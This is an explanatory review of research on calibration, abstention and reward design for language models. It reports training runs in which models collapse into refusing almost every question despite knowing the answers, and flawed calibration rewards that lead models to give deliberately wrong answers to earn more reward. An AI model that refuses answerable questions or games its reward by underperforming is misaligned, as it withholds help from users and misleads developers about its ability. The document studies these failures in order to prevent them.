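If confidence estimates improved automatically with accuracy, training them separately would be unnecessary. Minderer and colleagues tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The newest models, including vision transformers, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated, reversing the trend that Guo and colleagues found. More accurate models also tended to be better calibrated on corrupted or otherwise unusual images.

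But accuracy did not seem to be the cause. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images. Increasing the pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images improved accuracy but left one network's ECE after temperature scaling unchanged at 1.85%. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture mattered more.

Minderer and colleagues also compared two models on the total penalty for errors and abstentions. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had the lower penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%, however heavily errors were weighted relative to abstentions. They found the same in the other model families they studied and advised choosing the most accurate model in such cases. This is sound advice for choosing between existing models, but the accuracy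 gap in this comparison was much larger than the calibration gap. The comparison also leaves open whether abstention training could have improved the more accurate model.

Even the direction of the relationship between accuracy and calibration can depend on how researchers calculate ECE. Suppose they divide 40,000 images into 100 groups of 400 by confidence. In a group where a perfectly calibrated model is right 60% of the time, chance alone produces an average gap of about 2 percentage points between confidence and measured accuracy. At 95% accuracy, the gap is about 0.9 points. Less accurate models therefore tend to look worse calibrated than they are, especially when the groups are small. In one set of models, Minderer and colleagues found that changing the number of groups reversed the correlation between accuracy and calibration.

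Some results favour ordinary accuracy training. *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared eight algorithms on ImageNet-scale data and found that ensembles of ordinary classifiers were one of the two best ways to measure uncertainty, on both familiar and unfamiliar classes. In the study of 523 ImageNet classifiers by Galil and colleagues, one vision transformer could answer on 47% of images with 99% accuracy, or on 80% with 95% accuracy. The classifier with the best confidence ranking (an AUROC of 88.5%) had the fourth-highest accuracy. It outperformed Plex L (87.7%), a larger model designed partly for good uncertainty estimates and pretrained on four billion images.

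Yet across all 523 classifiers, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was only 0.03, and the correlation between accuracy and ECE was also close to zero. Some model families showed strong correlations, but these ran in opposite directions and so don't show up in the overall figures. In the DLA family, larger and more accurate models ranked their answers better but were worse calibrated, while in the XCiT family they ranked their answers worse but were better calibrated.

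Some training recipes produced vision transformers with the best confidence estimates in the study, but others produced models whose estimates were unremarkable. Galil and colleagues compared the recipes' pretraining data, optimisers and image augmentation but could not explain the difference. A developer who pursued accuracy therefore could not count on getting good confidence estimates as a by-product. The link Vaze and colleagues found between accuracy and detecting new classes was also weak among the most accurate models.

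In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether progress on safety benchmarks is just progress in general capability. For calibration, they calculated how closely accuracy correlated with two measures across models. One was the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more.

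| Calibration measure | Correlation with accuracy, chat models on MMLU | Correlation with accuracy, 44 image classifiers on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |

A positive correlation means that more accurate models scored better. The Brier score and RMS calibration error lead to opposite conclusions because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports complete certainty is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.10, which is better. Anyone who compares models by their Brier scores could easily conclude that calibration improves automatically with capability. Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error for comparing models.

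They also found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which have had only pretraining. Training the models to be assistants had apparently undone some of the calibration from pretraining.

Training for reasoning can damage abstention more directly. Using 20 datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues found that it made abstention worse by 24% on average. The datasets included questions with outdated information and questions whose answers are a matter of opinion. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) cites a similar conclusion about reasoning models from Song, Shi and Zhao's *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025).

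*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* reports experiments indicating that reasoning models often recognise internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain. If so, these models have the information they need to abstain but lack the training to act on it. A developer could supply that training or read the information out with a separate score, so the finding supports both approaches.

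### Leaderboards that treat a blank as an error

According to the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, confident guessing persists largely because of how developers evaluate language models. Accuracy scores always favour a guess over a blank answer. Developers use these scores to choose training data, architectures and algorithms, so the preference for guessing affects the model at many stages, even if nobody intends it.

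Of the ten benchmarks reviewed, only WildBench gives any credit for "I don't know", and even there a guess may score higher. WildBench's ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors.

Reporting calibration alongside accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, reports both accuracy and calibration error. But a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that users often need the system to withhold such answers, especially if they ignore low-confidence warnings.

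Their remedy is still to state the scoring in the question, which they now call an open rubric. With a closed rubric, the model receives only the question. An open rubric can give partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. For instance, 75% credit for "I don't know" creates the same incentive as a 3-point penalty for errors.

In February 2026, four models were tested on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The tests also included a simple filter, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table shows the closed-rubric results as percentages of all questions. The percentages of wrong answers and the break-even penalties were calculated from the published scores.

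| Model | Right, without and with filter | Wrong, without and with filter | Error penalty at which the filter breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 61 | 28 / 9 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 42 | 44 / 14 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 36 | 47 / 15 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 34 | 30 / 20 | 0.30 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the filter removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per hundred questions. It is worth using if the penalty for an error is more than about half a point, but it would lower the model's score on an accuracy leaderboard by 10 percentage points.

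Telling the models the rules changed their behaviour without retraining. When the prompt offered half credit for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, GPT-5's score on the penalty scale rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. When the prompt asked for a best guess every time, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Ordinary accuracy scoring had therefore understated how many questions the model could answer correctly, because it had declined to guess on some of them.

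Kalai and colleagues report that the filter helped all four models at every stated penalty, including zero. Abstaining can't help when the penalty is zero, so for that case they replaced the filter with a prompt that picks the better of two answers. The higher accuracy there shows that a second attempt is useful, not that an abstention method can win on an accuracy leaderboard. With a penalty of 1, the filter also helped when the models did not know the scoring, and it helped three of the four more than when they did. A leaderboard could therefore reward this kind of filter just by penalising errors.

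A second experiment compared two smaller OpenAI models. It was a new run, so its figures differ somewhat from OpenAI's earlier ones.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

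GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini in accuracy once both are told that wrong answers carry no penalty. The table also gives a rough measure of how well GPT-5-mini chooses when to abstain. Without being told to guess, it answered 36.8% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were right. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so about 9% of the extra answers were right, assuming that its other answers stayed the same. If it had kept its guesses on a random 36.8% of the questions, about 22% of them would have been right. A perfect choice of the same number of guesses would have reached 59%. GPT-5-mini therefore chose well when to abstain, though far from perfectly.

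### Whether incentives explain enough

GPT-5-mini is also hard to reconcile with the theory that leaderboards cause guessing. OpenAI released it even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and this lowered its accuracy, so the incentive to guess can't be overwhelming. A developer can also avoid the conflict by adding "make your best guess" to the prompt during accuracy tests and leaving it out for users.

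A lack of incentives also doesn't fully explain how the models behaved when told the rules. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four large models scored below zero without the filter, so they would have done better by never answering. If they had been guessing only because they treated errors as unpenalized, clearly stating the penalty should have stopped them. They may not have been able to judge well enough whether they were right, or years of development for accuracy may have produced a tendency to answer that a sentence in the prompt couldn't undo. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but abstention training might help with either.

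Some evaluations already penalise errors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a net score that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The AA-Omniscience index uses the same scoring, and its best score rose from barely above zero in 2025 to 54 in autumn 2026. This rise is encouraging, but it doesn't show that developers have improved abstention in response to the penalty, because the index also goes up when models know more.

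Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. A model could do well under explicit rules and still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question. The three categories they use (right, wrong and no answer) also leave out useful replies such as "I would guess 1974, but I'm not sure".

### The case for keeping the decision separate

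Different users need different thresholds, which is a good reason to leave abstention out of accuracy training. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym expansion with a false claim about how many people a lift can carry. Galil and colleagues note that the required accuracy or coverage is often unknown or changes with circumstances. They also note that some applications don't allow abstention but still need reliable probabilities.

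Suppose three people use the same model and lose different amounts from an error. The table shows the expected score for two answers, with 1 point for being right and 0 for abstaining.

| User | Cost of an error | Answer with a 70% chance of being right | Answer with a 40% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz player | 1/3 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Student | 1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Lift engineer | 9 | −2.0 | −5.0 |

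A model trained to abstain at a threshold that suits a student could give an engineer an answer that is too risky and withhold a worthwhile answer from a quiz player. If the model reported calibrated confidence, each of them could set a suitable threshold.

A separate score is also easier to maintain. A developer can recalibrate it for a new source of questions, replace it with a better one, or test it on a fixed set of answers without risking the model's accuracy. A model trained to abstain may need to be retrained whenever the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions change.

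These are strong arguments against training a model to abstain at one fixed error penalty. They are much weaker arguments against training the confidence score itself, since a better score would help all three users. Open rubrics also offer a way for one model to serve different users, because the prompt can state the penalty for an error. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at the engineer's penalty of 9 they still answered so often that they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

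## Rewarding language models for saying "I don't know"

Telling a language model in the prompt how heavily errors are penalised does not reliably make it abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models on questions in school mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% likely to be right. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, which at that penalty means an average loss of more than 9 points per question. The four models in the 2026 SimpleQA test responded more to stated penalties, but they also answered too often. Developers can instead train models to abstain by giving "I don't know" its own reward.

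### Imitating refusals

The simplest approach shows the model examples of refusals. R-Tuning looks for questions that the model fails on and uses "I don't know" as their correct answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested a version with three steps:

1. Sample 256 responses to each training question.
2. If none of them is right, replace the correct answer with "I don't know".
3. Train the model to reproduce the resulting labels.

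The labels describe what one model knew at one time. If that model later learns a fact or gets a search tool, training on the old labels teaches it to refuse questions it could answer. If it forgets a fact, the same training teaches it to guess. The developer would have to repeat the sampling after every substantial change and for every new model.

The test for what a model knows is also lenient. A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly per attempt has a 92% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 attempts, so training usually teaches it to answer that question.

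### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores responses that the model produces during training, so the training signal changes as the model changes. The usual rewards are +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". As under Chow's rule, answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ).

Policy-gradient methods make responses with high rewards more probable and responses with low rewards less probable. GRPO, a widely used version, samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each one and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training promotes or discourages it. With λ = 3, a group of four might look like this:

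| Response | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Wrong answer | −3 | −2.5 | −1.67 |

Abstaining becomes more likely here because the average reward is negative. If all four responses were the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Many developers also add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's response probabilities move away from those of the original model.

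TruthRL uses GRPO with λ = 1. Wei and colleagues compared it with a version that gives −1 to both wrong answers and refusals, so the model has no reward differences to learn from when a group contains no correct answers. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small openly available model, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Selective risk |
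|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, refusals scored as errors | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL answered nearly the same share of questions, but R-Tuning's selective risk was no lower than the untrained model's. R-Tuning apparently taught this model to refuse more often, but not which questions to refuse. On Qwen2.5 7B, R-Tuning lowered selective risk from 73% to 54%, but accuracy fell from 22.7% to 9.8%. TruthRL lowered selective risk to 41%, with an accuracy of 18.6%.

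Reinforcement learning can promote only responses that the model sometimes produces. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite 3.3 2B, a small IBM model that said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of difficult mathematics problems, and to none after reinforcement learning. Training the model on refusals first gave reinforcement learning some refusals to reward. Surprisingly, placing those refusals at random on 30% of the training questions worked better than using R-Tuning's labels. The model got 35% right and 26% wrong with random placement, compared with 21% right and 34% wrong with R-Tuning. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the number of refusals, since the R-Tuning stage produced about 60%. Their test had only about 100 questions, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

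### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues call their method Reinforced Hesitation. They trained copies of Qwen3 1.7B, each with a different λ, on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

With λ = 0, the model answered everything and got about 15% wrong. With λ = 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. With λ = 20, it abstained on every puzzle. The run with λ = 10 was more erratic, as the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at step 80 of training but only 10% by step 300.

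They also trained Qwen3.5 4B on competition mathematics. Raising λ from 0 to 1 cut the error rate from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Raising it from 1 to 10 cut the error rate by another 3.5 percentage points but lowered accuracy by about 25, so the more cautious model is better only if the penalty for an error is more than about 7 times the reward for a correct answer.

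An abstention can also be a signal to try again, since the model samples its responses at random and may answer on another attempt. Asking the λ = 1 model again whenever it abstained raised its accuracy on the puzzles from 77.5% to 92.5%. Passing each question through a chain of models, starting with the most cautious, reached 88.1% with an average of 2.2 attempts per question.

### Questions that have no answer

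In these experiments every question has a right answer, which the model may not know. *Abstain-R1* also trains on questions that nobody could answer, such as a request for *x*² + *y* when the problem never defines *y*. It gives these rewards, apart from a bonus for correct formatting:

| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | not possible |
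| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", right explanation of what is missing | −1 | 1 |

On a question that has an answer, even a wild guess scores better than a refusal. The rewards therefore train the model to detect missing information, but give it no incentive to abstain when a solvable problem is too hard for it.

The resulting 3-billion-parameter model refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4% before training, and gave the right explanation for 55.1%, up from 0.6%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, but the same training without unanswerable questions raised it to 67.5%. Much of that difference comes from false refusals, which were 20.4% when training included unanswerable questions and 0.5% when it didn't. Removing the penalty for false refusals raised them to 36.2%.

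### How training can end in refusing everything

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a reward that is right for a rational agent can lead a trained model to refuse everything. Suppose λ is 4.5, so the model should answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right. It has a 25% chance of being right on four-fifths of the training questions and a 95% chance on the rest.

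1. Answering a hard question has an expected score of −3.13, so training makes answering it less likely. Answering an easy one has an expected score of +0.73, which pushes the other way.
2. The model decides whether to answer using parameters that all questions share. The average score for answering is −2.36, so the hard questions win and the model becomes less likely to answer the easy ones too.
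3. As answers become rare, the model seldom tries an easy question and seldom earns the reward for it. The push towards answering fades.
4. The KL penalty should pull the model back towards its original habit of answering, but this pull fades for the same reason.

Write π for the probability of answering, *v* for its log-odds, *v*₀ for the original model's log-odds, *m* for the expected score of answering and β for the weight of the KL penalty. The total push on *v* for one question is

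$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\big[\,m + \beta\,(v_0 - v)\,\big]$$

The factor π(1 − π) multiplies both terms. The table shows both terms for an easy question, with β = 0.001 and an original model that answered 88% of the time.

| Probability of answering | Push from the reward | Pull from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.007 | 0.00007 |
| 0.01% | 0.00007 | 0.000001 |

The developer may not notice anything wrong, because the reward curve rises steeply and levels off, as it would in a successful run. The curve has this shape because answering everything scores −2.36 per question on average, refusing everything scores 0, and the best policy, which answers only the easy questions, scores just 0.15. Che and colleagues proved that in their simplified model the average reward approaches zero roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time.

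The collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, because the model's average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).
- The questions share a confidence signal with a limited range. If each question had its own parameter, training would arrive close to Chow's rule.
- Abstaining is an action that the model samples during training.

In experiments with medical multiple-choice questions, Jha and colleagues gave −1 for a wrong answer and varied the reward for "I don't know". Their results fit the condition about average scores. The second column is calculated from each model's accuracy before training.

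| Model | Average reward for answering everything | Reward for "I don't know" | Questions refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B | −0.06 | −0.25 | 7% |
| Granite 2B | −0.06 | 0 | 78% |
| Granite 2B | −0.06 | 0.3 | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.35 | 0 | 16% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.35 | 0.3 | 41% |

Models mostly refused only where refusing everything scored higher than answering everything. Even then, a model does not always collapse into refusing. In the mathematics experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, the accuracy-trained model was right 88.6% of the time, below the 91% needed to avoid losing points on average at λ = 10, but the model trained with λ = 10 still answered about two-thirds of the problems.

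### When every penalty becomes 1

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem, because it can cancel the effect of λ. Suppose a group has seven refusals and one wrong answer. With λ = 9, the wrong answer's reward is 7.88 below the average and the standard deviation is 2.98, so its advantage is −2.65. With λ = 1, they are 0.88 and 0.33, and the advantage is still −2.65. A single right answer among seven refusals gets an advantage of +2.65.

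Once answers are this rare, the effective penalty for a wrong answer is 1, equal to the reward for a right one, whatever λ the developer chose. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. With λ = 9, where the threshold should be 90%, this teaches the model to give answers that are right only 60% or 70% of the time. When answers to these questions are common, training correctly pushes the model towards abstaining, so it settles at roughly one answer per group. The group size, usually chosen for computational reasons, therefore determines how often the model abstains.

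### The language-model experiments

Che and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5 1.5B with short factual questions. The first token of each response had to be one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, which let them read the exact probability of an answer. On four-fifths of the training questions, the model was right 15–35% of the time, and on the rest it was right at least 90% of the time. Their training method does not divide by the standard deviation, which rules out that division as the cause of any collapse.

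On 500 other questions that the model knew well, the median probability of answering fell in all three runs from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and was no higher than 0.00002 after 8,000 steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right on 94–97% of these questions, so it had stopped answering even though it retained the knowledge.

A control experiment removed the rewards for the hard questions and kept the KL penalty. The median probability stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, which is strong evidence that the hard questions had caused the refusals. At the end of the main runs, the reward gradient was zero and the KL penalty's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, whereas the control's reward gradient was 108.

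A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, although the model initially answered only about half of the questions it could answer. Its answering rate stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. The median returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so many questions remained unanswered. The theory predicts this late recovery. The λ = 10 puzzle run collapsed and recovered in a similar way, which Mohamadi and colleagues interpret as the model learning when to answer and when to abstain.

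These experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how common it is. Che and colleagues chose the mixture of questions to meet their conditions, used one family of models, and did not test refusals written in ordinary sentences.

Che and colleagues also suggest two reasons why TruthRL did not collapse. First, it uses λ = 1, so turning every penalty into 1 changes nothing. Second, answering probably did not lose points on average on its training questions, which may have been selected or accompanied by retrieved documents. The test results make this plausible for questions with documents, where the Llama model that always answered was right 52.2% of the time, just above the 50% needed to break even. Without documents, it was right only 36.7% of the time. The second explanation therefore depends on TruthRL's training questions, and Che and colleagues did not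 measure the average score on those.

### Replacing the refusal with a confidence report

As a remedy, Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, and applying the abstention threshold only when the system is in use. Every confidence report receives a score, so the training signal does not disappear when confidence is low. The reward combines the Brier score with a bonus for correct answers. Without the bonus, a model could raise its reward by giving reliably wrong answers and reporting low confidence in them.

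They trained the 1.5B model this way on the same mixture of questions, using a small added layer to read its confidence from its internal state. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The coverage figures appear to refer to the questions the model knew well, and the accuracy figures to a wider set. The 7B model reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05 in a single run.

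The confidence report avoided the collapse, but the smaller model still withheld about a fifth of the answers it should have given. The results also provide little evidence about confidence that a model states in words, because the added layer produced the numbers.

### Adapting the reward for abstaining

Other researchers keep refusal as an action the model can take but change its reward. Che and colleagues say such rewards can introduce a bias. UCPO, a 2026 method, tries to counter this bias by computing the advantages of uncertain responses separately.

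Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, study models that search Wikipedia before answering. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for refusing. Even a refusal reward of 0.05 led a model without prior search training to refuse 99.9% of questions, although answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 5%. They used no KL penalty, so a failure of that penalty cannot explain the result. Reward normalisation probably contributed. In a group of wrong answers and refusals, dividing by the standard deviation makes a difference of 0.05 count as much as a difference of 1. Once the model rarely answers, normalisation also raises the chance of being right above which training favours answering from 5% to 50%.

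Their method, AWA-RL, gives each question its own reward for refusing, and lowers that reward when the model refuses more often than expected. The starting value is

$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where *p* is the share of earlier attempts at the question that were right, with a minimum of 5%, and γ controls how strongly training encourages answers. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns 0.45 on a question with a 5% success rate and 0.04 on one with an 80% success rate. Answering pays when the success rate is above about 25%.

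| Training of Qwen2.5 7B, after practice with search | Right | Refused | Correct among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for refusing | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 22.5% | 66.4% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

With γ = 0.25, AWA-RL refused nearly as often as the model with the fixed reward, and its answers were 1.5 points more accurate, a modest improvement in choosing what to refuse. The larger benefit is stability, since without prior search practice AWA-RL refused 25% of questions at γ = 0.2 and did not collapse. It needs a round of sampling to estimate the success rates, and these estimates become outdated as the model improves, much like R-Tuning's labels. The adjustment for excessive refusals corrects only the overall refusal rate.

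### Stating the required accuracy in the prompt

A model trained with one penalty for wrong answers suits only users who want that penalty. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), put a randomly chosen accuracy target in each training prompt and set the penalty to match. Its models behaved almost identically at every target. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a model on varying penalties and found that it responded only weakly to them. They suggested that a single model may lack the capacity to handle every level of risk.

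*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., October 2026) traced ERT's failure to the division by the standard deviation. When a group contains only two kinds of outcome, such as wrong answers and refusals, this division cancels out the size of the penalty. The size has an effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals, which were rare and became rarer during training.

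Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group average but doesn't divide. That exposes the model to very large penalties at high targets, so RLEC also multiplies all rewards for a target *p* by (1 − *p*)^*b* and gradually raises *b* from 0 to 1. For a 90% target, the rewards for right and wrong answers start at 1 and −9 and end at 0.1 and −0.9, which keeps their ratio, and therefore the threshold, the same.

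Raising the target from 10% to 90% increased Qwen3 4B's abstention from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. When He and colleagues restored the division, the model again behaved almost the same at every target. This is good evidence for their explanation and shows that limited capacity was not the main obstacle.

A right answer scores 1 − *p*, a wrong one −*p* and a refusal 0. The shortfall in the table is how far accuracy among answers missed the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 90%. Responding to a target is easier than meeting it, since with a target of 90%, accuracy was only 81%. Results for a 30-billion-parameter model varied greatly by subject.

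| Test | Accuracy when answering everything | Average shortfall | RLEC's score | Score after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.8% | 0 | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 78.6% | 0.3 points | 0.353 | 0.329 |
| Questions on supplied texts (HotpotQA) | 66.6% | 0.9 points | 0.258 | 0.222 |
| AA-Omniscience | 20.0% | 20.9 points | −0.015 | −0.198 |
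| SimpleQA Verified | 8.3% | 36.8 points | −0.132 | −0.309 |

Of these five tests, RLEC raised the score most on the two about obscure facts, but a model that refused every question would have scored higher on both. The model was trained on mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions, so it had little practice at recognising gaps in its factual memory.

He et al. also compared RLEC with RLCR, which trains a model to report a confidence with every answer and lets the user set the threshold. Averaged across eight tests, RLCR scored higher with the 4B model (0.173 against 0.153), and RLEC scored higher with the 30B model (0.188 against 0.146). RLEC offers finer control, since it responded to targets one percentage point apart, while RLCR's reported confidences were all multiples of 0.1. But the 30B models' risk–coverage curves were nearly the same, so training refusal as an action gave users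 more settings without clearly improving which answers the model withheld.

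## Training language models to report confidence and abstaining afterwards

A developer can keep a model from learning to refuse everything by training it to report its confidence with every answer, and applying a threshold for abstaining only after training. This is still post-hoc selection, except that the model is trained on the confidence score as well as the answer.

### Why the reward needs a bonus for being right

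Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, called their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, answers it, writes a short analysis of where it might be wrong, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1 for a right answer and *c* = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

An answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 earns 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong.

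Suppose that an answer has probability *p* of being right. The first term is then worth *p* on average. The second is the Brier score, whose expected value is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Subtracting gives

$$E[R] = p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the model earns the most by reporting its confidence honestly. It then earns *p*², which grows with *p*, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, while one with a 40% chance earns 0.16.

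Without the bonus for correctness, an honest model's expected reward would be −*p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 1/2. On any question where *p* is below 1/2, the model could raise its expected reward by becoming less likely to answer correctly. The table shows the expected reward for an honest report under this reward and three others. The log score is a proper scoring rule whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the report gave to the actual outcome.

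| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | RLCR | Correctness with doubled Brier score | Correctness with log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Wherever a value is negative, the model would score higher by answering with gibberish and reporting zero confidence, which earns 0. This happens when the chance of being right is below 50% with the doubled Brier score, or below about 65% with the log score. Damani and colleagues proved that other proper scoring rules can replace the Brier score if their penalties are bounded and the bonus is large enough. The log score's penalty has no upper limit, so no finite bonus is enough.

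Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether real models exploit these flaws. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the paragraphs removed. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
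|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the doubled Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected from the incentives. A developer who looked only at average accuracy could mistake this loss for slow learning.

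Analyzing the incentives shows when deliberate errors would increase the reward, but not whether a model will learn to make them. With the doubled Brier score, accuracy hardly changed on the BigMath mathematics problems but fell almost to zero on those in DeepMath-103K. Damani and colleagues saw no deliberate errors when they used the log score on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. However, the log score reduced accuracy to zero in an artificial guessing game that kept the model uncertain. A reward with none of these flaws can still lead to poor training results. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, one such reward gave 33% accuracy on the easier DeepMath-103K problems, while a reward for correctness alone gave 53%.

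### A confidence report as abstention at every threshold

RLCR's reward has no term for abstention, but it is equivalent to an abstention score averaged over thresholds. The score is 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, with the threshold τ drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The answer is released if the stated confidence *q* exceeds τ, and otherwise the model abstains. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns *q* − *q*²/2 and a wrong one −*q*²/2. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − *q*)² and −*q*², which are RLCR's rewards.

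Tan and colleagues proved a general version of this. Every smooth reward that makes honesty and best effort optimal is a weighted average over abstention thresholds, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. RLCR therefore trains one model for the quiz player, the student and the lift engineer. A developer with mostly cautious users could give high thresholds more weight.

### How well RLCR worked

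Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained models for accuracy alone and took confidence estimates from three sources: the model's stated confidence, the average probability of the words in its answer, and a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained to predict whether the answer was right.

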